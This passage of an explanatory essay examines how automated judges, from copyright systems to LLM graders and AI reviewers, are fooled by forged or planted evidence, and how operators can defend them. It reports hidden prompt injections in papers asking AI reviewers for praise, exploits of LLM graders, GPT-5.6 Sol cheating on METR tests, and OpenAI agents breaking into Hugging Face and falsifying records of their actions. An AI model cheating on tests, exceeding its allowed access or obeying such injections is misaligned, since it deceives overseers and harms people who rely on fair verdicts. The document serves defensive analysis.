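| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Repaired grader, based on Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

If Qwen2.5-72B graded other answers the way the grader in the earlier example did, a model would have to solve about 69 percent of the problems before honest attempts earned more than empty answers.

To fix this, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences, labelled as wrong answers, to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. An earlier grader, trained from the same model on only the ordinary examples, already had an average failure rate of 1.1 percent and a worst case of 11.5 percent. Most of the improvement over Qwen2.5-7B therefore came from general training in grading, and the extra examples mainly reduced the remaining failures.

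The repair didn't make the grader unreasonably strict. On 500 answers that the researchers also graded by hand, its grades matched theirs as closely as GPT-4o's did. Both scored 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1.

Other remedies were less reliable. Zhao and colleagues had graders reason step by step and took the majority of five verdicts, which aren't independent because they come from the same model. The method lowered the average for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8 to 50.9 percent but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6 to 40.4 percent.

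Hiding the question from the grader helped more. On school arithmetic, it cut the average for Qwen2.5-72B from 87.6 percent to zero, presumably because the grader could then only compare the answer with the reference. On more general questions, it cut the average only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent, and graders often need to see those questions to judge the answers fairly.

The repaired grader's near-zero false-positive rate applies only to ten known answers. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) reports a search for more such answers, which found sets of short answers with false-positive rates above 90 percent in 22 of 24 combinations of grader and question set. The fixed list of ten reached only 54 to 72 percent. Separate detectors may not catch such answers either. A survey, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), cites a test in which three detection methods missed 40 to 100 percent of manipulations.

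### Instructions hidden in papers

*Positive review only* (Nikkei Asia, July 2025) revealed that 17 research papers posted online contained hidden instructions telling AI tools to review them favourably. Their lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries. The text was white or tiny, so human readers wouldn't notice it. Lin found 18 such papers, most of which simply asked for a positive review or a recommendation to accept. Three dictated which strengths to praise and which trivial weaknesses to mention. Lin considers 18 a minimum, because authors could hide instructions in the version they send to a conference and remove them before publishing the paper.

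The practice may have started with a social media post in November 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. Jonathan Lorraine, a researcher at the chipmaker Nvidia, used the post to suggest hiding guidance for overly harsh AI reviewers.

It is unclear whether any of these papers benefited. Lin cites research in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. But in Lin's own test, hidden instructions made no difference when the user explicitly asked the model for criticism.

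Some authors said they were only trying to catch reviewers who broke the rules. A professor at Waseda University in Japan who co-wrote one of the papers called the text a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI. Another author, quoted in the Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), compared it to putting hot sauce in your lunch to catch a colleague who steals it. The Decoder reported that a professor at KAIST in South Korea called the practice unacceptable and announced that one of the papers would be withdrawn.

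The authors' complaint about AI reviews has some basis. Smithsonian magazine quotes the biologist Timothée Poisot, who called the trick "brilliant" and had received a review with a chatbot's reply left in it. But as Lin argues, a genuine trap would expose the reviewer without helping the author. These instructions get the author a better review, and an author who received one would have little reason to report the reviewer.

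ICML, a leading machine learning conference, rejected the authors' defence. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), its organisers said that hidden requests for a favourable review were misconduct, even though reviewers were forbidden to use AI. They compared such requests to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't supposed to accept one. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the conference to reject the papers of people who break its rules and to share their names with other conferences and journals.

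Publishers and conferences have different rules on using AI in peer review. Lin reports that, as of July 2025, Elsevier prohibited it, while Springer Nature allowed limited use if reviewers disclosed it. For its 2026 conference, ICLR required authors and reviewers to disclose any use of AI and held them responsible for what it produced.

### Organisers' traps

In its statement, ICML allowed hidden text intended to detect AI reviewing, and the conference used such text itself in 2026. Some reviewers had agreed not to use AI at all, while others could use it for limited purposes. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers hid an instruction in every paper telling AI models to include two phrases in the review. They chose the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, which allows more than 14 billion pairs, so a reviewer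 was extremely unlikely to write both by chance.

ICML's organisers found that 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI had used it, in a total of 795 reviews, or about 1 percent of all reviews. A person checked each case before the organisers deleted the reviews. Authors must often review other papers in return for having their own considered, and ICML rejected 497 papers because the authors designated to do this had broken the agreement. Some of those papers presumably had co-authors who had done nothing wrong.

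Agarwal and colleagues calculated a probability of 0.0001 that they would flag even one innocent review by chance. The method misses more AI-written reviews than it wrongly flags innocent ones. Most models they tested followed the hidden instruction over 80 percent of the time, but reviewers could also avoid detection by finding the hidden text or rewriting the AI's answer. The 795 flagged reviews are therefore a minimum, and probably come mostly from people who copied the answer without much thought.

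A few months later, NeurIPS, another large conference, used hidden text in the same way. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), one reviewer, the computer scientist Sören Auer, noticed the text after converting a paper to another file format, assumed the authors had put it there and rejected the paper. He reversed the rejection after finding similar text in a second paper and reading online about the organisers' trap.

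The trap had made innocent authors look guilty of misconduct. The NeurIPS organisers told reviewers who asked about the text not to penalise the papers, but that wouldn't help authors whose reviewers never asked. Auer also objected that treating reviewers as suspects damages the trust peer review depends on. Nihar Shah reported "overwhelming support" for the effort at ICML, but he led it and so isn't a neutral judge.

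### Three scores for one model

AI agents sometimes look for weaknesses in the tests they are given, which makes their scores hard to interpret. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures an agent's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the time horizon doesn't show how long the agent can keep running.

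To estimate it, researchers work out how long an expert needs for each task and fit a curve to the agent's successes and failures, as described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the time horizon, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β determines how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half.

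METR (2026) published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. In some tasks, the model obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer.

| How METR counted detected cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | What the count assumes |
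|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model would have failed every one of these attempts honestly |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Honest attempts would have gone about as well as on comparable tasks |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not stated | The model would have succeeded every time honestly |

If METR caught all the cheating, an estimate based on honest attempts would fall between the first and the last. Any cheating it missed counts as a success in all three estimates. Leaving out the detected cases inflates the estimate if the model mostly cheats on tasks it can't solve. The reward calculation for empty answers suggests that training could encourage this pattern.

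The estimates are so far apart partly because few tasks are long enough to test the strongest models. The version of the test that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, and only 31 of them take people eight hours or more. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating left several of the most informative long tasks with no data.

Results on a few long tasks can change a model's time horizon a lot. Suppose β is 0.7 and a model succeeds at 45 percent of tasks that take a person 16 hours. The formula gives a time horizon of about 12 hours. If counting cheating as success raises that share to 85 percent, the time horizon becomes about 191 hours. The higher number is an extrapolation, because nobody has tested the model on tasks anywhere near that long. METR's actual calculation uses all the tasks and estimates β from the results, but it also has to extrapolate when a model does well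 on the longest ones.

METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. Which one is used could also change how GPT-5.6 Sol compares with its competitors. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR concluded that the model wasn't significantly ahead of the best existing systems, but it based this conclusion on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

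METR thinks the model's rate of cheating can also depend on the wording of the instructions. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

### What agents' records reveal about motives

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

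"Want" here is an inference from what the agents did and from the reasoning they wrote as they worked. That reasoning may leave out some of what influenced their behaviour, but it is still useful evidence, especially since OpenAI tries not to train its models on their written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on them to hide their intentions. However, the agents exchanged messages and assigned each other work, so when hundreds of them gave the same reason for an action, many may have been repeating what others had told them rather than reaching it independently.

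The test may also have shaped the agents' behaviour. Its creators estimate that roughly 30 to 40 percent of its tasks can't be solved in the intended way. An agent that looks for a way around the scoring in one of these tasks might not do so in an ordinary one.

METR had about 1,300 transcripts, most of which were missing a small part of the agent's activity. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the recorded actions or results. All the falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests, but more careful ones would have been harder to find.

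The three investigators had six days on site and far more text than they could read, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the break-in. They made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, which may have made those agents' reasoning look better than it was. METR saw no sign that the analysis agents had lied but couldn't rule it out. OpenAI also set the period under investigation and could redact non-public information, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it.

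METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in its June evaluation, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. METR says that finding out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a traditional pre-release evaluation doesn't provide.

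## What the cases share, and how to design a judge that is harder to exploit

Some of the agents METR investigated had falsified records of their own actions. The automated judges in all nine cases are also vulnerable to falsified evidence, because the people they judge, or those people's enemies, supply much of it.

| Case | What counts as evidence | Who can forge it | What the attacker pays | What the target loses | How fast the judge acts | How slow the appeal is | Evidence of real harm |
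|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False copyright notices | A completed form | Anyone | A few minutes and a false name | Search traffic, sales, sometimes an account | About six hours at Google | Two to three weeks | Strong: a court judgment, though by default |
| Mass reporting | User reports | Anyone with an account | Up to about $50 for a script | Posts, an audience, an account | Not published | Two or three days for one TikTok creator; others never recover | Moderate: documented campaigns, unknown success rate |
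| Forged traffic | A source address | Anyone on a network that doesn't filter | A few packets | A server | Often after a few complaints | Often no appeal | Strong, but only about 25 servers |
| Fraud detection | Clicks, links, orders, reviews | Anyone | The price of the fake activity | Ranking, income, an account | Not published | Five days in the Taobao case | Strong for one Taobao seller, weak for publishers |
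| Tainted payments | Where money came from | Anyone who can send money | A small transfer | The use of a bank account | At once, after a fraud report | One to three weeks in South Korea, sometimes months | Strong: police counted over 350 extorted gambling sites |
| Blacklist matching | Resemblance to a known bad file | Anyone who can plant text or alter an image | Skill and computing time | Files, a mailbox, an account | At once | Depends on the product | Moderate for antivirus, none for Apple's scanner |
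| AI safeguards | Text in a prompt | Anyone whose text the assistant reads | A few model calls | An answer or a whole session | Seconds | No appeal; one operator took 12 hours to find the cause | Weak: mostly laboratory tests |
| Spam filters | Words in a message | Anyone who can send email | Hundreds or thousands of messages | A wanted message | At once | Until the user checks the spam folder | Weak: tests on stored mail |
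| Automated graders | The work itself | Its author | A line of hidden text | Rivals lose a fair comparison | Seconds | No general procedure | Attempts certain, benefit unproven |

Attackers who used copyright notices, user reports, forged packets and small payments needed to know little about how the judge worked. US law lists what a copyright notice must contain, and the South Korean blackmailers only had to know that banks freeze accounts that receive stolen money. Attacks on spam filters, AI guards and graders take more study, because the attacker has to find out which words produce the desired verdict.

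The two types of attack need different defences. A judge can stop forgery by requiring proof of where the evidence came from. That proof doesn't help against a hidden instruction in a research paper, because its author really did write it. The operator then has to limit what attackers can learn, or base decisions on something they can't easily change. Fake orders are somewhere in between, because Dong's student really did buy from Paper Pass, but Taobao was wrong about who had arranged the orders.

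Forged or planted evidence has caused most of the well-documented harm, perhaps partly because its victims notice. A shop owner with a frozen account will complain, while a customer whose spam filter hid a competing bid may never find out. But forgery also takes less skill, so an operator with a limited budget should deal with it first.

### When a false accusation pays

A false accusation pays, on average, when

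*pv* > *c* + *rs*

Here *p* is the chance that the judge acts on the accusation, *v* is what that action is worth to the attacker, *c* is the cost of making the accusation, *r* is the chance that somebody catches the attacker, and *s* is the penalty.

Suppose *p* is 0.3, *v* is 50, *c* is 2 and *rs* is 5 (for example, a 5 percent chance of a penalty of 100). The accusation is then worth 15 on average and costs 7, so the attacker can expect to gain 8. If the operator adds an identity check that raises *c* to 12, the total cost rises to 17 and the attacker can expect to lose 2.

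Honest complainants have to go through the same check. Suppose 1,000 people have genuine complaints, the judge acts on 90 percent of them, and the value of a successful complaint to the person who makes it is spread evenly between 0 and 50. If complaining costs 2, it is worthwhile for the 956 people with more than about 2.2 at stake. If the check raises the cost to 12, the minimum rises to 13.3 and only 733 people complain. The check therefore stops about 220 honest people from complaining and adds roughly 7,300 to the total cost for the rest. In practice, the people who give up won't always be those with the least at stake, because an identity check is harder on a frightened victim than on a company's lawyer.

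Charging only people whose complaints fail would be fairer. If every complainant paid a deposit of 12 and lost it when the judge rejected the complaint, the attacker would lose it 70 percent of the time, or 8.4 on average. This would raise the attacker's total cost to 15.4, just enough to make the attack unprofitable, while an honest complainant would lose only 1.2 on average. But the deposit works only if the judge can tell true complaints from false ones. If *p* were 0.8, the attacker would usually get the deposit back.

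Larger penalties have little effect when the operator can't identify the attacker. With *r* at 0.1 percent and *c* at 2, the penalty would have to exceed 13,000 to deter the attack in this example. YouTube says it closes tens of thousands of accounts a year for trying to abuse its copyright tools. That is a small penalty for someone who can open another account, and the share of abusive requests on YouTube's public form was above 6 percent in both 2023 and 2025.

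### Evidence that outsiders can't forge

The best defence against forgery is to use evidence that an outsider can't produce. The companies that complained about Tor relays could have waited for the sender to complete a connection, which someone using a forged address practically can't do. A platform can have users forward the original of an abusive message instead of a screenshot. These checks lower *p* and are little trouble for honest people. They do miss some real offenders, such as scanners that never complete a connection.

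A genuine record can still mislead if attackers can create as many records as they like. In 2023, Twitter's recommendation algorithm lowered an account's reputation score when other users unfollowed, muted, blocked or reported it. According to *CVE-2023-29218*, an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, attackers exploited this in March and April of that year by coordinating these actions across many accounts. Twitter called the use of these signals a deliberate design decision. That is reasonable, because people block spammers, and an algorithm that ignored blocks would help spammers. But the score apparently didn't distinguish users who had independently tired of an account from users who had agreed to attack it.

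An operator can also collect evidence itself instead of waiting for reports. *Effects of algorithmic flagging on fairness* (2020), a study of Wikipedia, discusses software that marks suspicious activity for human moderators. It notes that such systems may be less vulnerable to strategic flagging, since a group of angry users can't influence them by filing reports. But a vandal can still study what the software flags and avoid it.

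### Ignoring false reports or punishing their senders

When Google began to ignore spam links instead of demoting the sites they pointed to, saboteurs could no longer use those links to harm other sites, but people who built spam links to their own sites had less reason to fear a penalty. Operators face the same choice with false reports. They can just reject them, or they can also punish the people who sent them.

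*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) compared these options in simulations where AI agents competed to market products on social media, run chatbots or fish in a shared lake. The agents had rules to follow and could report others for breaking them. Half of the agents in each simulation were bad. In one version, the researchers trained the bad agents on harmful advice and insecure code, which had nothing to do with the simulated work or with reporting. These agents still sent many false reports against competitors in the marketing and chatbot simulations. In the fishing simulation, their reports were mostly accurate, perhaps because they gained from removing anyone who overfished.

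The table compares five ways of handling reports. A higher score means the method removed more bad agents for each good one, and removing agents at random would score 1. The last column is for bad agents explicitly instructed to use reports as a weapon.

| Response to a report | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Chatbots told to abuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the accused at once | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
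| Check the report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.36 |
| Check it, and remove the reporter if it is false | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 6.83 |
| Weight reporters by past accuracy, then check | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.62 |
| The same, with growing penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.83 |

Checking reports beat immediate removal in eleven of the twelve combinations Ye and Steinhardt tested, even though the checker was a very small language model. They write that it did better in all twelve, but the published scores for the remaining one are equal.

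Removing false reporters worked extremely well against agents with orders to lie, but worse than chance against the trained chatbots. The method treated one mistake as harshly as a campaign of lies, and good agents sometimes made mistaken reports or had correct ones wrongly rejected by the checker. A platform that doesn't know how many of its reporters are malicious would take a big risk by adopting this method.

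Yahoo Answers, a site where users answered each other's questions, did not penalize users for false complaints, according to *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015). The paper reports that human inspectors checked each complaint, usually within a day, and suggests that Yahoo may not have wanted to discourage good citizens. Most complaints there were justified, but that may not be true on a platform where sellers or political groups gain from getting each other removed.

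### Weighting reporters by past accuracy

Giving more weight to people whose earlier reports proved correct works like the deposit described above, except that reporters stake their influence instead of money. In Ye and Steinhardt's simpler version, an agent with *t* confirmed reports and *f* rejected ones has a reputation of

(2 + *t*) / (3 + *t* + *f*)

A new agent therefore starts with a reputation of about 0.67. When several agents report the same competitor, the system adds up their reputations and checks the accusation once the total reaches 0.67. Agents who often lie can no longer trigger a check by themselves, which also reduces the number of checks.

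A patient liar could keep a fairly good reputation by mixing true reports with false ones, so the stricter version makes each false report count more than the one before by replacing *f* with *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*). The table shows the results when *k* is 3.

| Reports so far | Reputation, simple version | Reputation, stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10 true, 10 false | 0.52 | 0.07 |
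| 90 true, 10 false | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| 180 true, 20 false | 0.90 | 0.22 |

The stricter version quickly silences someone who lies half the time, but it also gradually silences an honest reporter who is right 90 percent of the time, because their mistakes keep adding up. This had little effect in the simulations, which lasted only 15 rounds. A real platform would have to let old mistakes expire.

The simulations also had a fixed set of agents. On a platform where anyone can join, an attacker could open a new account for each accusation and start at 0.67 every time. Starting newcomers lower would prevent this but would also weaken a genuine victim's first report.

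In *Trusting Spam Reporters*, Zheleva, Kołcz and Getoor (2009) tested reporter weighting on 30 days of complaints from users of a large email provider, about 1.5 million a day. Their system grouped nearly identical messages and added up the trust scores of the trusted users who had reported each group. If the total crossed a threshold, the system classified that group as spam.

A set of 34,803 trusted users, fewer than 1 percent of the provider's accounts, reported 43.8 percent of the known spam groups that had got past the existing filter. They sent 92 percent of their reports within a day of receiving the message, compared with 83.5 percent for other users. The 43.8 percent figure applies when a single trusted report is enough, and it dropped sharply when the system required several, because most people rarely report anything. The researchers couldn't measure how often the system would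 block legitimate mail, because nobody had labelled the legitimate messages.

Few users lost trust in this test, presumably because the system didn't exist yet and so nobody was trying to game it. Zheleva and colleagues therefore simulated 1,000 users, 15 percent of them malicious, who sent half of the daily reports. They varied how much trust a user gained for a correct report and lost for a false one.

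| Gain for a correct report | Loss for a false report | Malicious share of trusted users | Honest users who became trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 14% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 8% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0% | 78% |

With the strictest settings, the system kept out every malicious user but also 22 percent of the honest ones. The simulated attackers were spammers who falsely reported spam as legitimate, and the system lowered users' trust scores only for that kind of report. Zheleva and colleagues acknowledge that the score of someone who reported every message as spam might never fall. Mailing lists are the most likely victims, because some subscribers complain about them anyway. The test therefore provides little evidence about how the system would handle saboteurs who earn trust by reporting real spam and later use it against a competitor's newsletter.

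### When the crowd decides who is accurate

A reputation system needs a way to decide which reports were correct. Ye and Steinhardt used a separate checker, but many systems compare reporters with the majority, which an attacker may be able to influence.

Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter, has this problem. Volunteers write notes about misleading posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. The algorithm predicts each rating as

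μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

where μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is, *i*ₙ is how helpful the note is, and *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the biases of the rater and the note. This lets the algorithm discount approval from people who simply share the note's bias. Its basic rule is to publish notes with *i*ₙ above 0.4 and a bias between −0.5 and 0.5. It also removes raters who often disagree with its decisions.

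Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated ratings by 10,750 people. Some of these raters rated poor notes honestly but deliberately gave helpful ones low ratings. The filter removed most of them as long as they made up less than about 10 percent of raters. At about 12 percent, or roughly 1,300 people, the filter failed completely, and every note the algorithm published was unhelpful.

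The bad raters didn't need a majority or any coordination, because they only had to push helpful notes below the 0.4 limit. Once there were enough of them, they shifted the consensus that the filter used to judge accuracy, so it no longer counted their ratings as inaccurate. The simulations don't show that anyone has done this on X, and a real attacker would need many accounts that X accepts as raters. But they do show that a reputation system can suddenly stop working when it measures accuracy by agreement with other raters.

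*Auditing the Auditors* (2026) proposes weighting raters by how stable their past residuals are, meaning the differences between their ratings and the model's predictions. If a rater is always 0.2 too strict, the algorithm can correct for that. A rater who is 0.5 too high one day and 0.5 too low the next is less useful, even if the errors average out to zero. This weighting should protect honest people who consistently disagree with the majority. It wouldn't necessarily stop someone who rates honestly for a year and then starts rating dishonestly, since their earlier record would be stable.

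*Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023) found mixed support among users for giving some reporters priority, and that support varied with the context. It also warns that a platform's measure of accuracy may alienate committed reporters whose idea of harmful content differs from the platform's. Many users struggled to understand the categories in reporting forms, so an honest reporter could lose priority by choosing the wrong one.

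### Reversible actions and fast appeals

An operator can also make false accusations less valuable by choosing a milder action or reversing mistakes sooner. Suppose the *v* of 50 in the example came from a 30-day suspension and each day was worth the same to the attacker. An appeal that ended the suspension after 12 days would lower *v* to 20. The accusation would then be worth 6 on average, less than its cost of 7. This doesn't work when the damage is immediate, as when a live stream ends or a private image spreads.

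YouTube's Content ID lets rightsholders earn money from a video instead of blocking it. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that they chose this option in more than 90 percent of claims. The video stays online, which is better for an uploader who wants an audience. But an attacker who wants money would prefer a share of the advertising revenue to a removal, so the milder action can increase *v*. Holding disputed revenue until the dispute ends would reduce that incentive.

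In September 2022, YouTube cut the time claimants have to answer an appeal from 30 days to seven. It also let some uploaders with blocked videos skip the initial dispute, which can take another 30 days. For these uploaders, the longest wait for the claimant's final answer fell from 60 days to seven. But a rightsholder who is away for a week can lose a valid claim.

Of the 179,008 appeals against claims from the second half of 2023, 54 percent succeeded. The successes include cases where the claimant didn't reply in time, so the 54 percent doesn't measure how many claims were wrong. Only 6 percent of uploaders who lost an initial dispute went on to appeal, and some of the others may have had good cases.

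Uploaders may give up because losing an appeal can lead to a copyright strike. YouTube lets a claimant schedule a removal seven days ahead, which gives the uploader time to avoid the strike by cancelling the appeal or deleting the video. About 84 percent of failed appeals ended in one of these ways. The delay helps uploaders who made a mistake, but it also pressures innocent uploaders to back down. European law requires platforms to offer free appeals, but uploaders who fear the penalty for losing may not use them.

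### Second checks and human reviewers

A second check reduces false positives only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each of two checks wrongly accepts 10 percent of false accusations. If they are independent, both accept 1 percent. If the second check copies the first check's verdict half the time and is otherwise independent, both accept 5.5 percent. Requiring both checks to agree also makes the judge miss more real violations. If each check independently recognises 95 percent of them, both will recognise about 90 percent.

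Operators can limit this burden by reserving the second check for severe penalties or likely targets. Meta's cross-check programme gives some posts an additional review before Meta acts on them. Meta asked its Oversight Board how to reduce excessive enforcement through this programme while "retaining business flexibility". This wording suggests that commercial interests also affected how the programme worked. If so, the people most likely to get a second review might not be those most likely to be falsely accused.

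Human reviewers can notice things that software misses, such as a nonsensical company name on a copyright notice, but attackers can overwhelm them with false reports. Suppose a team can review 1,000 cases a day and receives 900. If an attacker adds 200 false reports a day, the backlog grows by 100 cases a day, and after a month every new case has to wait three days, even if the reviewers reject every false report. Shortening each review to clear the backlog will probably lead to more mistakes. Reviewing the most reported posts first would let the attacker decide what the team works on.

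People can't review everything at the scale of Google Search, and Meta is also handing more of its review work to AI. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* claims that AI found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes, and that it reduced user reports of accounts impersonating well-known people by 80 percent.

These are the company's own figures for selected problems, and presumably few of the cases involved someone trying to frame an innocent user. Still, if software can handle the routine cases, reviewers will have more time for the ones where a mistake would lose someone their account or income. With a fixed budget, an operator probably gets more from twenty careful reviews of account closures than from two hundred hurried reviews of single posts.

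### Random audits

Appeals are a poor guide to how often a judge is wrong, because many innocent people don't appeal and many appeals come from guilty people. A random audit avoids this problem. The operator draws a random sample of decisions and has reviewers judge them again without knowing the original verdict or how many people complained.

The sample can be fairly small. If about 10 percent of removals are wrong, checking roughly 3,500 of them will usually estimate the error rate to within one percentage point. But if attackers caused only one in 10,000 removals, a sample of that size would have about a 70 percent chance of missing all of them. The operator should also take separate samples from cases that attackers are more likely to cause, such as accounts that suddenly receive many reports.

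Measuring a judge's accuracy requires knowing how many decisions it made as well as how many were mistakes. Meta's *False Positive Volume*, an explanation of one of its measures, points out that the number of wrongful actions rises with the amount of enforcement, even if accuracy stays the same. Likewise, a company that makes 100 million removals and gets 10 percent of them wrong can halve its mistakes by making only 50 million, without becoming more accurate.

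This complicates Meta's claims about its 2025 policy change. Meta said early that year that it had halved its enforcement mistakes, but Engadget reported that it had also taken down less content overall. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025*, the company was still planning to add measures of its mistakes to its regular enforcement report. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* then put the reduction in mistakes in the United States at more than 75 percent.

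In its third-quarter report, Meta finally said what share of its removals were correct, which was more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram. Outsiders can use these figures to track its accuracy from then on, but not to check the earlier claims.

The number of violations Meta missed is just as hard to interpret. SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, objects that Meta now uses its looser rules of January 2025 to measure how common violating content is. A post that Meta no longer forbids drops out of the statistics, even if it does as much harm as before. An outside auditor could avoid this by judging a sample of posts under both the old and new rules.

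### Testing for induced false positives

A sudden rise in false positives can reveal that something has gone wrong. Meta reported that a bug more than doubled its false positives for a very brief period in late 2025. Monitoring false positives might also reveal a large attack, but an attack on one shop or journalist would hardly change the total.

An operator has to try such an attack to find out whether it works. It could create harmless test accounts and ask a team to get them suspended, as companies already hire people to break into their networks. The team should record how many attempts succeed and what each attempt costs, which gives rough values for *p* and *c*. Six successes in 20 attempts would suggest *p* is about 0.3, although the true value could easily be anywhere from about 0.12 to 0.54. The operator could repeat the test after each change to the judge to see whether the attack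 is still worthwhile for an attacker.

Tests that only look for missed violations can suggest progress even when a newer model is easier to turn against harmless requests, as Meta's later Llama Guard models were. Testing for induced false positives leaves less of the budget for finding misses, and a written record of successful attacks would help real attackers. These drawbacks are manageable compared with discovering the weakness only after innocent people have been harmed.

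### Secrecy and the right to reasons

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century cryptographer, argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. By analogy, an operator should be able to publish how its judge works without making it easier to exploit. People who lose an account or an income also have a strong claim to know why. Operators reply that every explanation helps anyone probing the judge.

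The analogy with ciphers is imperfect, because most judges have nothing like a key. A cipher's owner can replace a key in seconds, and the key has too many possible values for an attacker to guess. A spam filter's rule takes more work to replace, and senders can gradually infer it from the filter's verdicts. But some defences fit Kerckhoffs's principle. A platform can announce that it audits 1 percent of reports at random, and a false reporter still won't know which ones.

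Experiments on AI guards suggest that an operator might gain more by restricting attackers' repeated tests than by hiding how the model works. Hiding Llama Guard 3's parameters gave it little protection from attackers who could still query it. Attacks on GPT-4o worked about 15 percent of the time when attackers could test their text on it and almost never when they couldn't, though the methods also differed in other ways.

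A large field experiment in Kenya supports openness about decision rules. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, modelled how hard it is for people to change each kind of behaviour and designed decision rules to account for this. In the experiment, these rules performed better than ones produced by standard machine learning. The method is meant to work even when people know the whole rule. But it needs good estimates of how hard each behaviour is to change, and it concerns people who change their own behaviour to get a better decision, whereas framing someone else may be much easier.

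Openness also lets outsiders find mistakes. Truong and colleagues could test Community Notes because X had published its code. Meta and TikTok have adopted the same core algorithm but don't give researchers access to their data or their versions of the algorithm, so outsiders can't run the same test on them. But attackers can also run X's code to work out how many accounts they would need for an attack.

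Access to the source code of Twitter's recommendation algorithm could help both defenders and attackers. Dark Reading's *Twitter 'Shadow Ban' Bug Gets Official CVE* reports that the researcher Federico Andres Lois found a weakness in the algorithm by reading code that had leaked and that Twitter later published. He could then warn the public that groups could damage an account's reputation "without recourse", but anyone planning such an attack could have read the same code. It isn't clear whether the attackers in March and April 2023 learned the method from the code or guessed that mass blocking would hurt an account.

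Explaining a single decision carries less risk than publishing the whole rule, especially when the accusation is false, because the explanation goes to the target and not the attacker. If Taobao had told Paper Pass which orders looked suspicious, Paper Pass could have helped trace them, and Dong would not have seen the explanation. He could have attacked a shop of his own to get one, but that takes more time and money.

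How much an explanation helps an attacker depends on what it contains. In the earlier example, a spammer needed seven test messages to locate a hidden threshold to within 0.8 points. A filter that reported a score of 71 against a limit of 70 would reveal the threshold after one message. If a bank names the suspicious payment, an innocent customer can dispute it, while a blackmailer who sent it learns nothing new. *Cleaning Up the Streets* suggests explaining the categories in a reporting form, which would help confused users but hardly help anyone who is lying on purpose.

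Operators should therefore publish their rules and tell people the evidence against them, but keep exact scores and thresholds secret. They should also expect this information to leak, and be able to change a threshold once outsiders know it. Amazon's bribed employees allegedly sold internal information of this kind.
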